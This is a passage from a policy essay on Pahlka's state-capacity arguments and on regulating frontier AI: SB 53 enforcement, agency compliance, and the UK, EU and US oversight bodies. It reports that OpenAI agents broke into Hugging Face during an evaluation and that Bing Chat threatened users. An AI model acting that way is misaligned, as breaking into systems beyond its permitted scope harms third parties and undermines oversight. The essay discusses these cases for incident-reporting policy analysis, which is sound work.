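Laws based on outcomes carry a risk that Pahlka says less about. An agency judged on how many claimants return to work can improve its figures by focusing on people who would have found jobs anyway. Procedures are a poor measure of success, but they give each claimant something specific to demand. A law based on outcomes would have to keep some of those individual rights.

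### Direct File and the student aid form

Pahlka's 2024 essay ends by comparing two agencies to argue that "People, not rules, build state capacity." The Internal Revenue Service assembled an internal team to build Direct File, a free online tool for filing taxes. In a survey of people who used the pilot, 90% rated it excellent or above average and 86% said it increased their trust in the agency. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracts for its new student aid form and botched the launch. It lost track of 70,000 emails containing documents from applicants' parents, and some students could not get their aid offers in time to enrol.

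Direct File and the student aid form are not quite comparable, because Direct File began as a pilot for a limited group of taxpayers who chose to use it, while the student aid form had to work for everyone at once. Still, starting small was a choice, and Pahlka recommends it.

The student aid form has since recovered. The Education Department released the next version in stages, starting with small groups of students in October 2024 and opening it to everyone that November. The administration halted Direct File, which Brookings counts among the useful projects lost in the cuts of 2025. The form's recovery supports Pahlka's advice about testing. Direct File shows that a good team and satisfied users can't protect a service once political leaders no longer want it.

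### DOGE and the Three Horizons essay

Pahlka has been cautious about DOGE, which attacked many of the same procedures she complains about. On Conversations with Tyler in March 2025, Tyler Cowen asked her whether breaking things now might let a later administration rebuild them better. She said she didn't know, and that this was "the disruption that we're getting, whether it's the disruption we wanted".

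A year later, she was more willing to name a benefit of DOGE. Her essay *A Three Horizons Framework for Government Reform* argues that DOGE exposed how brittle government had become and, whatever harm its methods did, created political openings for structural reform. (Roughly) Daily excerpted the essay at length on 28 April 2026 in *The greatest danger in times of turbulence is not the turbulence*.

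One of those openings is a push to bring contractors' work in-house, which Pahlka has wanted for years. Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, told NOTUS that he and the White House budget director have encouraged agencies to do this. But the Social Security Administration lost 1,727 customer service representatives between the start of 2025 and May 2026, and had hired a little over 500 people for its call centres by the middle of 2026. According to Brookings, DOGE also presented AI as a way to cut jobs, which gave the remaining staff a reason to resist it.

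Pahlka's essay uses a framework from the systems thinker Anthony Hodgson. Horizon 1 is the present, failing system, Horizon 3 is the one reformers want, and Horizon 2 is the work in between. She divides Horizon 2 into work that helps create the new system and work that keeps the old one going by relieving the pressure for change. She puts much of her own career in the second group, including Code for America, which supplied skills that governments should have developed themselves.

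Pahlka thinks this work was often right at the time. But she now expects AI, pandemics and other shocks to put more strain on government than small repairs can handle. AI also raises people's expectations, since those who use it to draft an appeal against an insurance company will soon find even a well-designed web form tiresome. She wants rescue work to continue, but with more funding overall and a larger share of that funding going to structural change.

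Pahlka concedes that there is no objective test for telling the two kinds of work apart. The working capital fund could be a first step towards flexible budgets, or it could make a bad budget system just tolerable enough to survive. Reformers may not learn which is true for years. The Recoding America Fund is backing an attempt at structural change in North Carolina and has provided fellows to help. The legislature there has asked the state's personnel director to propose a complete replacement for the state's civil service system.

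### Politics and incentives

Better capacity helps only if the people in power want a programme to work. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that Medicaid work requirements, under which some people must prove they work or lose their health coverage, are designed to make the system run badly. A more capable agency would not solve that problem, and might enforce the requirements more efficiently. In the same interview she called the political system, rather than AI, "the binding constraint".

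Pahlka replies that nobody has properly tested the political will for simpler government, because nobody has shown legislators what a simpler programme would look like. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that reformers could fix about 80% of the problem before they reached real ideological disputes. Pahlka liked the number but warned that even pointless rules have defenders. She also argues that faster implementation would help voters connect a policy with the politicians who passed it. Both replies are plausible, and in both she accepts that capacity needs political support first. Her fund is trying to organise that support among legislators of both parties, and in her 2026 essay she calls for more lobbyists and advocates to join the cause.

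Broughel (2026) raises a separate objection in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, arguing that AI can make an agency more productive without improving its decisions. If officials' incentives stay the same, they may use AI to write more impressive justifications for what they already wanted to do. Broughel, an economist, also expects AI to make some of the information agencies receive less reliable. A detailed comment on a proposed rule used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that the sender had something at stake, but AI lets anyone produce one easily.

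Broughel was answering the legal scholar Nick Caputo, not Pahlka. Caputo replied that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to check agencies' reasoning, though he agreed that legal reforms are probably necessary. Broughel's objection applies less to Pahlka's programme than to Caputo's, because she begins with the incentives that reward officials for following procedure. Broughel's own remedy, to hold agencies accountable for outcomes, is much the same as hers.

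His warning does apply to agencies that adopt the tools and skip the reforms. An AI system could write the paperwork for all 300 FISMA security controls in an afternoon. The team would launch sooner, and nobody would have much reason to ask which controls made the software safer.

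## Whether the argument extends to laws on AI companies

Pahlka has said little about regulating AI companies. In her main statements on AI, she takes no position on licensing frontier AI developers, testing their models or making them liable for harm. Her most relevant remark is about how fast regulators work in general. In her Three Horizons essay of April 2026, which (Roughly) Daily excerpted, she expects AI to lead people to hold regulation and enforcement, as well as benefit offices, to a higher standard. She writes that multi-year rulemaking becomes "indefensible" once a small team can map a body of regulation in a week.

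In that remark, Pahlka treats AI as a tool for regulators and doesn't say what they should require of the companies that make it. Her point is also more persuasive about drafting rules than about the rest of the process. AI can sort thousands of comments overnight, but companies and the public still need time to study a proposal, and the agency may have to defend the final rule in court.

She came closer to the subject in March 2025, on Conversations with Tyler. She said AI is the first technology of its importance that cannot be traced back to government research money, so officials "don't really even understand it". This oversimplifies the history, because the Pentagon's research agency funded AI for decades, but private companies did build the frontier models. She also said the relationship between those companies and the US government still had to be sorted out, but did not say how.

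Others have carried the argument further. A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency for technology. By "regulatory debt" they mean the problems caused by stretching old laws to cover new industries. Pahlka also complains about a problem that has built up over decades, but hers is the accumulation of rules nobody removed rather than Congress's failure to pass new laws.

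Pahlka's experience with the US Digital Service suggests caution about creating new agencies. She told Cowen that it always had far less power than the existing technology and purchasing offices, because its founders added a unit without dismantling anything. A new AI regulator could likewise have far less power than the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies.

### Writing rules, checking compliance and enforcing

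A regulator of AI companies has to write rules that people can apply, find out whether companies follow them, and act when they don't. Pahlka has not applied her argument to these tasks, so what follows is an inference from her work on agencies.

The cascade of rigidity could affect how a regulator writes rules. Suppose a law tells developers to test models for dangerous abilities. The agency's guidance might list five suitable tests, and its inspectors might then treat those five as the whole duty, even after they become inadequate for newer models. But companies have more reason to read rules narrowly than government software teams do. A compliance officer who lets a team skip some FISMA controls takes a risk and gains nothing, whereas an executive who reads a safety rule narrowly may get a product out months earlier. Companies also have lawyers who can contest an unreasonable reading.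 The agency may therefore become more rigid while the company increasingly does as little as the text allows.

Her point about expertise applies best to checking developers' safety tests. Officials who can't judge a vendor's product are unlikely to be able to judge those tests, and in both cases the easiest source to ask is the company itself. Checking frontier models also takes computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that the law scholar Kevin Frazier warned at a panel that only people with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold the labs accountable. Better hiring and shorter procedures would not provide that access.

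Enforcement depends more on legal powers and political will, but Pahlka's account of blame still helps explain it. She says that people who work in the bureaucracy are "always just waiting to be sued". An official who expects a well-funded company to fight every penalty may prefer not to impose one.

Yet a government with limited expertise can still act forcefully. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, which had to stop offering its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than ordinary law. The episode complicates a simple version of the capacity argument, because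 the government had enough power to stop a release without a new agency or statute. More expertise would have given officials a better basis for deciding whether to stop it and on what conditions to let it resume.

### A safety plan under California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer's framework might promise that, before each release, outside biologists will test whether the model helps people make a weapon.

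The company posts this plan on its website, where journalists, researchers and competitors can read it. No official has to approve the plan. The company reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and also sends the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The Attorney General enforces the law.

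Officials can check whether the plan covers the subjects the statute lists, and compare it with what the company publishes when it releases a model. But under SB 53, the state doesn't send inspectors to repeat the biologists' tests. An earlier version of the bill required audits, but legislators removed that requirement before it passed, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state relying on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

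Suppose the company skips the biologists but says it used them, and an employee tells the Attorney General. The statute protects employees who report serious dangers or violations. The Attorney General can sue because the law forbids materially false statements about compliance and requires the company to do what its plan says. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The relevant duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

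A company's expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the state discovers and proves a violation. With a 20% chance and the maximum fine of $1 million, it is $200,000. Doubling the chance by hiring investigators raises it to $400,000, which is still little compared with the value of releasing a major model a month early. Several violations would cost more, and a public scandal might cost much more than the fine. But more staff would mainly raise the chance of proving a violation, and only legislators can raise the maximum fine.

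The case is harder if the plan promises only "appropriate expert testing". The Attorney General would then need specialists to say what was appropriate, and the company could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the law. A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. This is nearly the opposite of FISMA, where officials demand more than the law requires.

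States are trying to close the gap with outside checkers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point to a new Illinois law that will require frontier developers to use independent auditors, and to California, which will soon start approving and supervising organisations that verify AI risks. These arrangements reduce the number of technical staff a state needs, but someone in government still has to tell a good auditor from a lenient one. Ramzanali and Lenhart draw the same lesson from FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers and a popular model for AI regulation. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Even so, Better Markets, an advocacy group they cite, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

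The weakness of SB 53 may spread beyond California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest laws that mirror what companies already do have passed, while more demanding bills have failed. It also finds that safety frameworks are one of four measures that keep recurring. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

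Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Daniel Ho, who signed the 2023 letter to OMB with Pahlka, both worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), on which SB 53 draws. Cuéllar co-led the report, and Ho was a senior adviser. Their involvement suggests that people who share Pahlka's worries about procedure inside government can support disclosure rules for companies, though it isn't evidence of her own opinion of the law.

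### When agencies neglect the rules

Pahlka's mechanism predicts that agencies will comply too much, but research on earlier AI rules found that they often complied too little. Lawrence, Cui and Ho, in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), examined two executive orders from the first Trump administration and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They broke the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried each one out. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also searched up to 220 agencies for the required transparency documents. Nearly half had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some agencies known to use machine learning.

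The method misses work that agencies did but didn't publish, so the true rate of compliance was probably somewhat higher. The inventories have also grown a great deal since then. But the missing inventories are harder to excuse, because they were meant to be public.

California had a similar failure more recently. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used to assist or replace human decisions. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, reports that the department polled agencies with two emails and then told the legislature that there were no such systems. But the Employment Development Department, where Pahlka worked during the pandemic, was using a commercial algorithm to score how likely claims were to be fraudulent, and the state's health insurance exchange was using software to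 process documents for eligibility decisions.

The difference between the two patterns can be explained by whether a rule can hold up an agency's work. A security checklist blocks a launch until someone signs, and the signer is safest asking for everything. If an inventory is late or thin, the agency's programmes carry on, and the person who compiled it usually has other duties. Pahlka (2024) already gives part of this explanation when she points out that agencies can have unlimited mandates but not unlimited priorities. She is writing about orders to adopt AI, but her point explains equally well why an order to report on AI may produce only a letter.

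Literalism may also make neglect easier. An official can define "high-risk" so narrowly that nothing qualifies, and still appear to have followed the law.

How a law on AI companies is likely to fail therefore depends on the kind of law. If an official must approve each model before release, Pahlka's mechanism predicts delay and demands for unnecessary tests. If companies send in reports and nothing happens until someone reads them, the greater danger is that officials neglect the reports. SB 53 is mostly the second kind of law, so California's experience with the inventory is a better warning for it than FISMA.

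### Staff and powers of four oversight bodies

The staff and budget figures below come from official statements made in 2024 and 2025. They are rough guides to scale and don't measure the same things.

| Body | Staff or money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (2025) | Tests models by agreement; no licensing power |
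| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff across all its work (2025) | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and fine their providers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | Tests models by agreement |
| California under SB 53 | No dedicated inspectorate | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |

Britain comes closest to having the capacity to oversee AI models without a law requiring developers to cooperate. Its institute has tested leading models before release, sometimes with its American counterpart, but a developer that refused would not break any licensing rule. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie explains that Britain otherwise regulates AI where people use it, through sector regulators, and argues for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release.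 The institute shows that a government can recruit serious technical staff before it passes such a law, but it is much less certain that the institute would keep its access if its findings threatened a profitable release.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed it to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, so a better chance of catching violations would matter far more than in California.

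The AI Office still needs to hear about problems. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the case to argue that the Act's duty to report incidents has important limits, and that regulators should interpret the duty according to its purpose so that similar cases don't go unreported. It also mentions an incident involving RubyGems and another involving an Australian government health portal. More analysts in Brussels would be little use if the law let companies leave such incidents unreported. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, which would be an early test of its new powers.

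The American centre has neither Britain's budget nor Europe's powers. It also depends on an executive branch that lost many of its technologists in 2025. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* questions the common assumption that technical capacity and oversight will always be found in the executive branch. The essay borrows the idea of graceful degradation from engineering, where a well-designed aircraft can still land after losing an engine. This usefully corrects Pahlka's programme, which mostly aims to improve agencies. An oversight system that also relies on states, outside auditors and courts may duplicate some work, but it can keep working if a president empties one office.

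Three major proposals in Congress would change the American position, though none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could observe testing directly, which SB 53 does not provide for. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

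### Whether capacity or law should come first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for building capacity before heavy regulation. They think AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, but that nobody can yet say which risks will matter most. Governments therefore can't write good detailed rules now. They also can't wait for certainty, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid overregulation while preparing to regulate well.

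Their example of a rule that came too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Pahlka has a similar worry about locking in rules too early, but hers is about rules on what public agencies may do with AI.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that when the stakes are this high, a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95% chance of being wasted. Pahlka's experience suggests that governments can't easily turn money into capacity. She told Cowen that Maine once spent far less than California on systems for enrolling people in food assistance and had much higher participation. California's large budget let officials keep adding requirements until the online form had 212 questions. An AI regulator with a large budget could make the same mistake with its reporting forms.

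*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* starts from the same uncertainty but argues for adopting process rules early. These rules make companies document or disclose things, as a nutrition label does, while substantive rules restrict what companies may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label supplies the missing knowledge.

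Companies otherwise decide which evidence the public sees. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. The essay also cites tobacco and fossil fuel interests, which used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

The two positions are closer than they sound. *Radical Optionality* itself recommends adopting reporting requirements, powers to gather information and protection for whistleblowers as soon as possible. Both positions are compatible with something like SB 53. They are likely to differ on binding limits, such as a rule that no company may release a model that fails a certain test. Winter and Bullock would wait to impose such limits until the need is clear, which leaves open who decides when it is.

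Another approach is liability, which makes companies pay when their models cause harm. Encode describes a choice between checking a product before release and punishing its maker afterwards, and notes that American technology policy has usually relied on punishment. Liability requires fewer agency experts, and it can influence a company before any trial if the company or its insurer expects to lose.

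But liability would require capacity in the courts instead, because judges and juries must work out what a developer should have foreseen. Pahlka told Cowen that the country already leaves too many decisions to courts, which "do not act quickly". She was talking about disputes over government action, but slow courts are a problem for AI liability too if models change several times a year. A court also can't make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe. And someone injured by a model will struggle to prove negligence without records of how the developer tested it, so liability works better alongside disclosure rules than in place of them.

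"Capacity first" amounts to delay if legislators do nothing until an agency is ready. An agency without a mandate has trouble getting a budget, and one that can't demand information will learn mainly what companies choose to tell it. But it would be unfair to call a proposal delay if it funds staff and requires disclosure now, and sets a date for deciding on stricter limits. Such a proposal would suit Pahlka's preference for testing a policy while it is still easy to correct, and an expiry date on the first rules would address her fear that they will outlast their usefulness.

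The timing matters because both tasks are slow. If it took two years to recruit a good team and 18 months for a law to take effect, doing one after the other would take three and a half years, while starting both together would take two.
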